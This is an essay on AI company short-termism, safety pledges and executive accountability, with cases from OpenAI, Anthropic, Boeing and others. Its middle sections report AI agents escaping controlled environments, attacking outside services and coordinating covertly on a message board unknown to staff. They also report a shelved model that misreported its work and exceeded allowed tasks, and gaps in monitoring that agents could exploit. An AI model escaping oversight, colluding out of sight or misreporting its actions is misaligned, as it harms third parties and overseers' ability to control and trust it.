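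After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and customers that the same thing couldn't happen there. In June 2026, Fried said he preferred Anthropic's design because a large enough majority of investors could abolish its Long-Term Benefit Trust. He called this a "kill switch" and expected it to stop the trustees from going too far. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had criticised the same feature, arguing that if stockholders can overrule the trustees, the trustees may be unable to do anything stockholders dislike.

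Both could be right, depending on the precaution. Patient investors should accept a delay that prevents an accident expensive to the company, so trustees who feared the kill switch could still insist on that delay. The same investors would have much less reason to accept a delay that mostly protected people outside the company. Trustees who avoid provoking investors may therefore be able to correct the company's short-termism but not its neglect of harm to outsiders.

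The IPO changed who can overrule the trust. Public investors now have less than half the votes on most matters, and if Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees together can overrule it. At OpenAI, the employees defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could do the same, but they also have votes. Their voting power makes a sudden revolt less likely, because the trustees can find out earlier how far the staff will support them. It also gives a say to people whose wealth depends heavily on the share price.

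Other founders have been slow to copy the idea. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both left OpenAI to start AI companies, and neither adopted a guardian structure. Fried thinks somebody might if Anthropic's works for 10 or 15 years.

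## What AI companies did when safety cost time or revenue

If AI companies focus on the short term, we should expect them to cut back on safety work when it delays revenue, especially when no outsider would notice. The best evidence against this would be a company that accepted an expensive delay because of a fault that only its own staff knew about. A delay after a public scandal is much weaker evidence, because even a very short-sighted executive wants to avoid angering customers and regulators this quarter.

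### Promises that came due

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Chips were scarce after ChatGPT's success, and any chip the team used could not serve paying customers or train the next product. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never came close to getting 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

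The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company had tripled its supply a year later, the promised amount would have been less than 7% of the total. OpenAI also didn't publish a schedule. It could have given the team most of its share in the fourth year and still kept the pledge, so outsiders couldn't tell that it was falling behind.

That fits the prediction about hidden cuts, but there are other possible explanations. OpenAI had no quarterly results to publish, and it needed chips to stay ahead of Google and Anthropic. Its leaders may also have thought the team's research was unpromising, which would make the decision a scientific judgement.

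Reports of shortened testing fit the prediction better. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week before its launch that May. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers were getting days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on GPT-4o and that automated tests had made its later work more efficient. Automation can speed up the search for known faults but is less helpful for finding faults that nobody has thought to look for. The Financial Times attributed the hurry to competition, and neither newspaper linked it to the end of a quarter or a funding round.

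Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic had not yet had to pause under that commitment when it dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the policy's earlier rules, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

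Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, blames competitive pressure. The new condition supports that reading, because a company without rivals would always have a lead, and its pledge would still hold. Anthropic was planning a staff share sale that month, so a financial motive is possible, but there is no public evidence of one.

The companies had to do little when they made either pledge. A company that promises caution in 2023 gets credit that year from talented researchers and worried politicians, but the promise becomes hard to keep only later, when a model is ready and a rival is close behind. Short horizons may therefore lead executives to make too many safety promises as well as keep too few. Executive turnover doesn't explain Anthropic's change, though, because the founders who made the promise were still running the company when it dropped the pledge.

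### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, though work on customer products continued.

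OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the attack, an estimate that leaves out the cost of the delay. The new monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

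The pause seems to have slowed research more than sales. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous category in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted its largest run on 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, 27 days after reaching that conclusion about the model's cyber capabilities.

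OpenAI has given more than one reason for stopping. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". According to Forlini, OpenAI had already committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing once a model reached the critical level. OpenAI later wrote that it had acted on its promise to slow or stop when it can't make a system safe enough "after the recent Hugging Face incident".

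When a company stops because of a rule it wrote before it was under pressure, the rule is keeping it from acting on short-term incentives, as a patient owner would want. It may only be limiting the damage if it stops because its agents have just attacked other businesses. OpenAI had both reasons to stop within a few weeks of each other, so the timing doesn't show which one led to the decision.

Before the attack, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Staff later said the agents had worked together for months, leaving notes for each other on a message board that no employee knew about. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that keeping close track of agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

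Fuller monitoring would have used a lot of computing power, and no outsider would have noticed its absence, so the short-termism claim predicts this gap. But OpenAI monitored the runs it thought most dangerous and may have sincerely believed the rest were safe enough, so the gap could also be explained by an honest underestimate of the risk.

The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet through flaws OpenAI hadn't known about, which it then fixed.

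This is better evidence of patience than the August pause. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and an impatient company could have corrected the one error and carried on. But OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny. A second attack on another company would have harmed it far more than losing 11 days of training, and soon enough to worry an executive who expected to leave within a year.

A pause also doesn't guarantee that the repairs work. On 22 October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that would have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes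 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### Releases that companies held back

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. It announced this shortly before its developer conference, where it has often presented new products. In internal tests the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

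The new model was less likely to quit when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, and customers would pay for that. OpenAI gave up the improvement because of faults its own researchers had found. It could probably have released the model without outsiders learning how badly those tests had gone, at least for a while. Of all the episodes in 2026, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that companies sacrifice safety when outsiders can't see what they are doing.

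Shelving the model is still far from proof that OpenAI was thinking long term. Businesses quickly notice when an AI agent exceeds its instructions or gives a false account of its work, so OpenAI already had a competitive reason to avoid this sort of fault. It also had a replacement on sale, GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. Shelving Astra's successor cost OpenAI only the extra revenue that a better version would have brought in. The decision would have been much harder for a company with nothing else to sell.

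Anthropic also slowed some of its work that summer. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also transferred about 150 engineers to strengthen its safeguards. If each engineer costs $1 million a year, the group costs $150 million a year, or about 0.2% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The products those engineers would otherwise have built could be worth much more.

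Halting evaluations is an odd sacrifice, because evaluations are themselves safety work. Stopping them prevents the tests from harming anyone, but it also removes a possible reason to delay the company's next model, unless the company holds that model back until the tests restart. The pause in training and the transfer of engineers are clearer signs that Anthropic chose to give something up for safety, though both came after its models had harmed outsiders.

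The evidence from Meta is weaker. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series because of safety and security concerns. As founder and controlling shareholder, he was free to ignore a disappointing quarter. But he mentioned the delay while suggesting that AI companies didn't need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present it as proof of Meta's caution. Companies also delay models that aren't good enough, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason was behind a delay.

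In June the White House told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6 because of concerns about cyberattacks. Hashim (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Sam Altman told staff the government would approve customers one at a time, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Similar concerns had blocked Anthropic's Fable model earlier that month.

OpenAI didn't choose that delay, so it isn't evidence of the company's willingness to wait. But it makes the later episodes harder to interpret, because from June onwards executives knew that the government might stop a release. A company that expects this loses less by holding a model back itself.

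Nearly all the voluntary delays of 2026 came after July, by which time AI agents had caused harm that outsiders could see. If long-term planning were the main cause, some equally costly delays should have come earlier. A few may have gone unannounced, since a company has little reason to say that a model is late because it failed a safety test. Models also became much more capable during the year, so a company planning for the long term might have seen a good reason to stop in August that it didn't see in January. Even so, the timing is easier to explain as a response to incidents.

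### Patient founders and close rivals

Many technology founders plan much further ahead than the short-termism claim suggests. Jeff Bezos kept Amazon's profits low for years while it built warehouses and data centres, and Mark Zuckerberg has spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality even though Meta reports its results every quarter. AI companies are now committing money to computing power they will use in 2030. Since their leaders can wait years for a return, they can presumably also wait another month for a safety test.

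Amazon's patience with its warehouses is a serious objection to any account in which executives simply can't see past the quarter. But the warehouses eventually earned money for Amazon, and a founder can be very patient about such investments and still neglect a precaution whose benefits go mostly to strangers or that gives a rival time to catch up. Founders who plan to dominate a market for decades may be especially reluctant to fall behind in its first years.

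People in the industry usually blame competition. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), insiders say that competition among companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. In June Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt development of the most advanced AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. When OpenAI announced its August pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries.

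Support for a joint slowdown helps distinguish racing against rivals from short-termism. Suppose a three-month pause would cost a company $8 billion in revenue that quarter, and pausing alone would also lose it customers worth $20 billion in later years. If every company paused together, each would avoid the second loss but not the first. An executive who cared only about the quarter would therefore dislike both kinds of pause equally, while one who feared rivals would much prefer the joint pause. The public statements fit an executive who fears rivals.

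A company risks little by stating support for a slowdown when no agreement exists to put it into practice. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will act alone on only one of its proposals for slowing the industry, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. That measure causes a delay only if the evaluators find a problem and the company acts on it.

When a listed company falls behind its competitors, its quarterly results soon suffer. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to models that compared poorly in practice with its rivals'. Customers moved within weeks, and investors could see the effect in the next set of results. Anthropic's executives now face pressure from competitors and investors at once, so it will be harder to tell which pressure caused a rushed release.

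Anthropic admits in its prospectus that new models may develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Executives can reduce this risk by allowing more time for testing, but competition makes that time expensive.

### What companies disclose about safety budgets and staff

Budgets would be better evidence than announcements, because a company can publicise a two-week pause while quietly cutting a research programme. But no leading AI developer appears to regularly publish how much it spends on safety or how many people work on it.

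Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This one-week estimate is the closest thing to a published safety budget. Safety's share of Anthropic's total computing power must be lower, because the total also includes the chips that serve customers. If research and development used half of the total, for example, safety would have used about 3% of it.

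This 6% isn't directly comparable to the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023 or the 20% it now uses for monitoring, because the three figures measure different things. OpenAI's pledge was a share of the chips it had secured by a certain date, and its monitoring figure is a share of the computing power used by the models it monitors. Anthropic also decided for itself what counted as safety work. One week's figure can't show whether the share is rising or falling, or whether it drops before a release, but publishing the same figure every week could.

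Figures for staff are even scarcer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked there on the safety of much more powerful future systems. This is one former employee's estimate for one kind of safety work, and it is more than two years old. Without knowing how many people already worked on safety at Anthropic, nobody can tell whether its transfer of 150 engineers doubled that number or barely changed it.

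Outsiders have tried counting publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures safety's share of the research that companies publish, but warns that this share may not reflect their real priorities. A company could publish twenty cheap papers and keep its most expensive safety project secret.

Counts of published papers help show which safety problems companies choose to work on. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving the use of human feedback in training, which can also make a chatbot more helpful, and 19 were about understanding what happens inside a model. None was mainly about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other or about controlling an untrusted model.

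They then asked what a company might gain from each kind of research, such as a better reputation, help complying with regulations or more useful products. They expected these incentives to remain weak for research on interactions between AI systems, and thought progress might be slow without outside funding.

Two years later, OpenAI's agents were coordinating on a message board that its staff had never seen. The count can't show that the missing research would have prevented this. It leaves out unpublished work and anything after July 2024, and OpenAI may have studied the problem privately. But impatient managers would probably first neglect research with little immediate value to their company, and here the neglected problem became real while most of the executives who had set the priorities were still in their jobs.

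## Who is responsible when the decision-maker has gone

When OpenAI found out in 2026 what its agents had been doing, most of its leaders were still in their jobs, so its board could at least question them. If a fault takes several years to appear, some of the people who let it through will probably have left.

Suppose Ruth, the chief executive of an AI company, has a new model almost ready in 2027. Her safety team wants eight weeks to test whether the model could help criminals break into hospital networks. She allows two, so she can release the model before a funding round. She leaves in 2028 and Omar takes over. In 2030, criminals use the model to shut down several hospitals, through a weakness the longer test would have found.

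### Five meanings of "responsible"

Ruth and the criminals both helped to cause the harm. A person's action usually counts as a cause if the harm wouldn't have happened without it. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (2017) points out that meeting this test makes someone one cause among many, but doesn't show that they were the main cause or that they were to blame.

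A person is morally to blame only if they also acted without being forced to and were not excusably ignorant of what they were doing. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. Ruth knew that her team wanted eight weeks. If a software error had cut the test short without anyone noticing, she might have released the same model and caused the same harm without being to blame.

By 2030 Omar is responsible in another sense, because he holds the post. Hospitals and reporters will expect him to explain the failure and put it right, whoever caused it. Liability is a separate matter, because a court might order the company to compensate the hospitals even if no individual did anything blameworthy, and an executive can behave badly without breaking any law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with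 liability, and so concentrate on who has to pay.

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever the actor answers to, such as a board, a court or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company that publishes its test results is being transparent, but it isn't accountable for them until a specific forum can question and judge it. Bovens thinks the possibility of consequences is enough to distinguish accountability from a voluntary explanation, even if the forum never punishes anyone.

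Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but his definition applies to companies too. It also explains why accountability after an accident matters beforehand, because people who expect a forum to judge them change their decisions to avoid a bad verdict. Ruth might have allowed all eight weeks if she had expected to answer for the test in 2030.

### The argument from departure

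The claim that executives escape accountability by leaving rests on three premises:

1. A person is accountable only if they may face consequences for what they did.
2. Dismissal, demotion and the loss of future bonuses work only on people the company still employs.
3. Latent harm often appears after the person who caused it has left.

A company often learns what an executive did wrong only after the executive has left, when it can no longer use its ordinary penalties. Unless somebody can impose another penalty, the former executive may be to blame while the consequences fall on a successor, a junior employee, the shareholders or nobody.

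The first premise comes from Bovens's definition. The consequences don't have to come from the forum. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements, but usually has to rely on parliament to enforce them. Similarly, an inquiry with no power to punish Ruth could hold her to account if a court might act on its findings. Bovens acknowledges that some scholars would reject the premise and say an official is accountable if she has to report, justify and debate a decision, even if she faces no consequences. By their standard, Ruth would be accountable in 2030 if an inquiry could make her testify.

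The second premise is true of the three penalties it names, but others can still apply to people who have left. Bovens gives the example of Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who faced a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice over allegations of nepotism and corruption. The publicity ruined her public image and her career. Leaving a job therefore doesn't end accountability, but it removes the penalties that an employer can impose most easily. The penalties that remain depend on the law, any contract the executive signed earlier and how much they still care about their reputation.

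How often the third premise holds depends on the hazard. Suppose a fault has a 1% chance of causing an accident in each of the next ten years, and the executive who allowed it leaves after three. If an accident happens in that decade, the chance that the first one comes after the executive has left is about 69%. For a fault that customers notice within a week, the chance is close to zero.

### Many hands, and one post held by many people

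Even if Ruth were still in charge, an inquiry might struggle to work out how much of the harm was her doing. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computer systems in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, extends it to machine learning. The paper describes how one group may choose a model's data and another its design. Developers then train many versions and keep the one that scores best, and somebody else monitors it after release. Parts of the system may come from another company, where just as many people worked on them. If the model causes harm, the mistake could lie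 at any of these stages or in how they fitted together.

Nissenbaum also warned that developers could treat bugs as a natural hazard that is nobody's fault. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because some errors are expected. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy in tests. Its makers can say that any particular missed cancer was one of the expected 6%. If accuracy falls well below 94% in real use, they may still call the shortfall a bug when carelessness caused it. A company might even blame the model, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting.

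It is still possible to find out who did what. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through borrowed components as a solvable technical problem. But this work takes time and good records, and both become scarcer as staff leave.

Bovens writes that an organisation's conduct often comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The problem grows over time as new committee members follow what they believe are the committee's traditions, add a few ideas of their own, and often leave before anyone can see that those ideas worked badly.

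The same thing can happen when several people hold one post in turn. Suppose three successive heads of testing each shorten a company's standard test by two weeks, taking it from eight weeks to two. The company then releases a model with a fault that takes five weeks to find. Each head can truthfully say that the fault would have got through even without their cut, because the test would still have lasted only four weeks, so by the usual test of causation none of the three caused the failure.

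Thompson deals with a similar excuse, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excused one person, it would excuse all the others too, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore also counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had nothing else been enough to produce the same outcome. All three heads' cuts count as causes, because if any one head had left the test alone, the other two cuts would both have been necessary for the fault to get through.

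The executives aren't equally to blame. The first cut the test from eight weeks to six, which would still have been long enough to catch the fault. The third inherited a four-week test and cut it to two, perhaps without asking why it had once lasted eight.

It also helps to specify what someone is responsible for. No single person is responsible for attacks on several hospitals, but the company's records may show who cut a particular test and who had asked them not to. Thompson accepts that this has a limit, because an inquiry could blame everyone who made a mistake as much as they deserved, and the total blame might still look small beside the disaster.

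### Who takes the blame instead

Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the organisation accountable, or the person at the top, or any member it chooses, or it can judge each individual on their own contribution. He thinks the individual approach is morally the best. It is also the only one that would require anyone to find Ruth in 2030. A regulator can fine her company, reporters can demand Omar's resignation, and managers can dismiss somebody junior without asking who set the length of a test three years earlier.

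A resignation or public apology can even make it harder to find out who was responsible. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) observes that leaders who "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, at least in politics, and that the search for others who were responsible often stops.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains how junior staff can end up with the blame. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technological system.

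One of her cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. During the accident, operators shut off the emergency pumps cooling the reactor because they thought there was too much water in the system. Newspapers blamed human error. But a relief valve had jammed open and was draining the water. The control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Workers had been told to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

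Elish argues that people concentrated on the operators' mistakes and paid too little attention to the managers, designers and regulators who had made those mistakes likely. She doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong. Her article uses a few well-known accidents as examples, so it can't show how common this pattern is.

Her argument is about who has control, but executive turnover probably makes the problem worse. The person on duty during an accident still works at the company, while the people who designed the system may have left. Suppose Ruth also cut the team that watches for misuse. On the night of the hospital attacks, one engineer has 400 alerts to check and misses the one that matters. The log records the engineer's name and the exact minute, but the decision to leave one person with 400 alerts has to be traced to a three-year-old budget.

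### Four executives

Ruth's case fits the argument. She helped cause the harm, she knew her team's concerns, and by 2030 her old employer can't dismiss her. But she might have an excuse.

Ruth could say that she had no choice because a rival was about to release its own model. Thompson compares officials who say this to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard in a storm or lose his ship. The captain still chooses how to respond to a storm he didn't cause. Ruth couldn't make her rival wait, but she could perhaps have released the model to a few trusted customers while the test continued. Whether that was realistic affects how much she is to blame.

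Hindsight bias gives her a better defence. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. An inquiry in 2030 would already know about the hospitals when it read the safety team's request. It might not notice that the team had made forty other requests that year, most of which turned out not to matter.

Thompson's standard allows for some of this. Ruth is negligent if she should have known that mistakes of this kind were probable, whether or not she could have foreseen this particular attack. His example is that people under strong pressure to finish quickly are more likely to compromise safety. But the standard can be too easy to meet. Every AI executive knows that criminals might misuse a model, so if "mistakes of this kind" means misuse in general, every executive whose model is misused will look negligent.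 A fairer inquiry would ask what the 2027 documents showed about this specific risk. It could also give those documents to reviewers who don't know what happened next and ask them how long the test should have been.

Omar's responsibility depends on what he knew. Suppose he finds the safety team's request in 2029 and learns that nobody ever ran the other six weeks of tests. He could run them now, but he would have to tell customers why, so he does nothing. Thompson holds people responsible when they have the knowledge and power to correct a defect and don't, even if the harm is very large. If Omar loses his job in 2030, it is partly because of his own failure to act.

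Ruth is still to blame for her decision in 2027, even though Omar could have fixed the fault in 2029 and by then she couldn't. She had all the power she needed at the time, and losing it later doesn't change what she did with it. She isn't to blame for Omar's year of inaction, unless she hid the request from him. But his inaction doesn't make him solely responsible for the attacks, because two people can each be fully to blame for their own decisions when both led to the same harm.

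Establishing what Ruth did also has a practical use, even though she can't repair anything. Thompson criticises the 9/11 Commission for declining to assign individual blame. He argues that nobody can redesign a post properly without knowing which decisions its holders made and what else they could have done.

If Omar had never seen the request, he would still have to deal with the attacks as chief executive, but he might not be to blame for them, depending on whether he should have asked which tests the company had skipped. A new chief executive who never asks may be negligent, but one whose predecessor destroyed the file is not.

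The third executive, Grace, runs a rival company. She made the same cut in the same month, and her model has the same weakness. The criminals happened to choose Ruth's model, and nobody has heard of Grace's decision.

Philosophers call this moral luck, a term that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced in 1976. Most people agree that we shouldn't blame anyone for things outside their control. Yet they blame a drunk driver who kills a child far more than one who gets home safely, even if the only difference is that a child stepped in front of the first driver.

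One reasonable answer is that Ruth and Grace are equally to blame for cutting the test, but Ruth owes more to other people. Cooper and colleagues argue that people who suffer harm should nearly always be among those entitled to demand an explanation. On this view, Ruth owes the harmed patients an explanation, while Grace so far has no victims to whom she owes one.

Punishing only executives who have accidents also punishes the wrong people. Suppose 100 executives cut a test and each face a 1% chance of an accident per year, while another 100 keep the test and each face a 0.5% chance. Over ten years, about ten of the first group and five of the second will have an accident. A forum that punishes everyone who has an accident will punish about 15 people, a third of whom kept the test, and will miss about 90 of the 100 who cut it.

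Grace's case also weakens the third premise. Her board can ask her now, before any attack, why she allowed only two weeks, while it can still dismiss her and she can still run the missing tests. People are accountable for their past conduct, and hers has already happened even if the harm has not. The obstacle, as Downer identified, is that the board can't reliably calculate whether two weeks was enough. The board also has to know that somebody asked for eight weeks.

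Peter, who led the safety team in 2027, asked for the eight weeks and resigned after Ruth overruled him. Both had left long before the attacks, so a rule that took money from every executive who had left before the harm appeared would penalize them both alike. And if the company's file records only that the safety team tested the model for two weeks before release, Peter may look more responsible than Ruth.

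He isn't to blame for the cut, but somebody might ask whether he should have done more. If he never told the board, and the board would probably have listened, his quiet resignation made the release easier. If he told the board and it sided with Ruth, he had few realistic options, especially if he had promised to keep company business confidential.

Peter would benefit from being asked to account for himself, because he could then explain what he had done. Bovens points out that forums often approve of people's conduct and sometimes reward it. A former executive whom nobody can question also has no official way to clear their name.

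### Can the company answer for itself?

It may seem simpler to hold only the company responsible. It still exists in 2030, has far more money than Ruth, and can repair the model. The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the best-known defence of this position in 2007, arguing that an organisation is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and has control over which one it takes.

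He rejects the idea that a company's decisions are just the decisions of its members added together. Suppose a board of three will release a model only if the tests were adequate and the safeguards work. It votes on each question separately and follows the results:

| | Were the tests adequate? | Do the safeguards work? | Own view on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Release |
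| Second director | Yes | No | Don't release |
| Third director | No | Yes | Don't release |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Don't release |

The company releases the model because each question got a majority of yes answers, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. If the release does harm, those two can say they were against it, and the other director can say they sincerely believed the model was safe. Pettit thinks a group can be responsible for an outcome even when none of its members is.

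Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2009) call this conclusion "too quick" in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*. Somebody chose the voting rule, and the second and third directors could see before the release that it had produced a result they both thought was dangerous. They could have asked for another vote. In this example, at least, they may be responsible for letting a bad procedure stand, even if they aren't responsible for the judgements that went into it.

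Pettit may be right that companies can be morally responsible, but Thompson doesn't think the practical question depends on it, since a court can fine a company whether or not it is a moral agent. He objects only to holding the organisation alone responsible, because that treats everyone in it as equally guilty or equally innocent, and people still bear the cost.

Those people may not have been there when the company made the decision. If 40% of the company's shares have changed hands since 2027, then 40% of a fine in 2030 falls on investors who didn't own those shares when Ruth cut the test. They could have paid less for the shares if they had known about the risk, but nobody outside the company knew. Ruth, who sold her shares in 2028, pays nothing. The attacks could also bankrupt the company before it can be fined.

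The company should still compensate the hospitals and repair the model, since it has the money and the engineers. But a fine on the company in 2030 gives Ruth a financial reason to be careful in 2027 only if she can be made to bear some of the cost after she leaves.

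## Failures that surfaced after the decision-makers had left

Like the invented Ruth and Omar, real executives and officials have left their posts before anyone questioned their decisions. Four well-known cases involve an airliner, a car part, a government debt scheme and a chatbot. Two others, at the robotaxi company Cruise and at OpenAI, became known within weeks or months, while most of the same people were still in charge.

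| Case | Decision | Departure | Harm appeared | Recognition | Sanctions | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | August 2011: the board launched it under chief executive Jim McNerney | McNerney, July 2015 | October 2018 and March 2019 | March 2019 | His successor lost his job and paid $1 million | Boeing, over $2.5 billion at first; insurers, $237.5 million |
| GM ignition switch | 2002: engineer Raymond DeGiorgio approved it | Chief executive Rick Wagoner, 2009; DeGiorgio, 2014 | By 2005 | February 2014 | 15 employees lost their jobs | GM, $900 million to the government and about $595 million to victims, plus lawsuits |
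| Robodebt | Early 2015: officials proposed it and Cabinet approved it | Department head Kathryn Campbell changed departments in 2017 and resigned in 2023 | By early 2017 | November 2019 | Campbell's suspension; reprimands, fines or demotions recommended for four serving officials | Australian taxpayers |
| Character.AI | September 2022: founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas released the chatbot | August 2024 | February 2024 | October 2024 lawsuit | None known | Undisclosed settlement |
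| Cruise | 2023: expansion under chief executive Kyle Vogt | Vogt, November 2023 | 2 October 2023 | October 2023 | Vogt resigned; nine others lost their jobs | Cruise, about $2.1 million in penalties and a reported $8 million to $12 million to the victim |
| Medicare portal | 2026: OpenAI ran the test; nobody has publicly named who approved it | Not known | 18 June 2026 | August 2026 | None known by the October hearing | No compensation known by then |

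Cases like these can't show how common the pattern is, because executives who cut a test without consequences rarely become the subject of a long report. To estimate a rate, a researcher would need a complete list, such as every American car recall over ten years, and would have to check whether the people who approved each faulty part still worked for the company at the time of the recall.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

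In February 2011 McNerney said Boeing would design a new small jet. Airbus was already selling a version of its A320 with more efficient engines, and that July American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. The next month, Boeing's board decided to put new engines on the 737, a 1960s design. This was quicker and cheaper than designing a new jet.

The bigger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so engineers added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. It acted on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

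Dennis Muilenburg succeeded McNerney in July 2015, more than three years before a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed all 189 people aboard. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157, and regulators grounded the aircraft. Insurance Journal's *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for ‘Horrific Culmination’ of Failures* (2020) reports that, after an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff in the House of Representatives blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, managers who weren't open about problems, and very weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

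McNerney only partly fits the argument from departure, in which an executive cuts a corner and leaves a successor with the accident. He was responsible for choosing the aircraft and for the commercial promise about training, but Muilenburg was in charge in 2016, when Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and more dangerous. Muilenburg was still in charge after the first crash, when Boeing kept selling the planes and an FAA analysis predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault.

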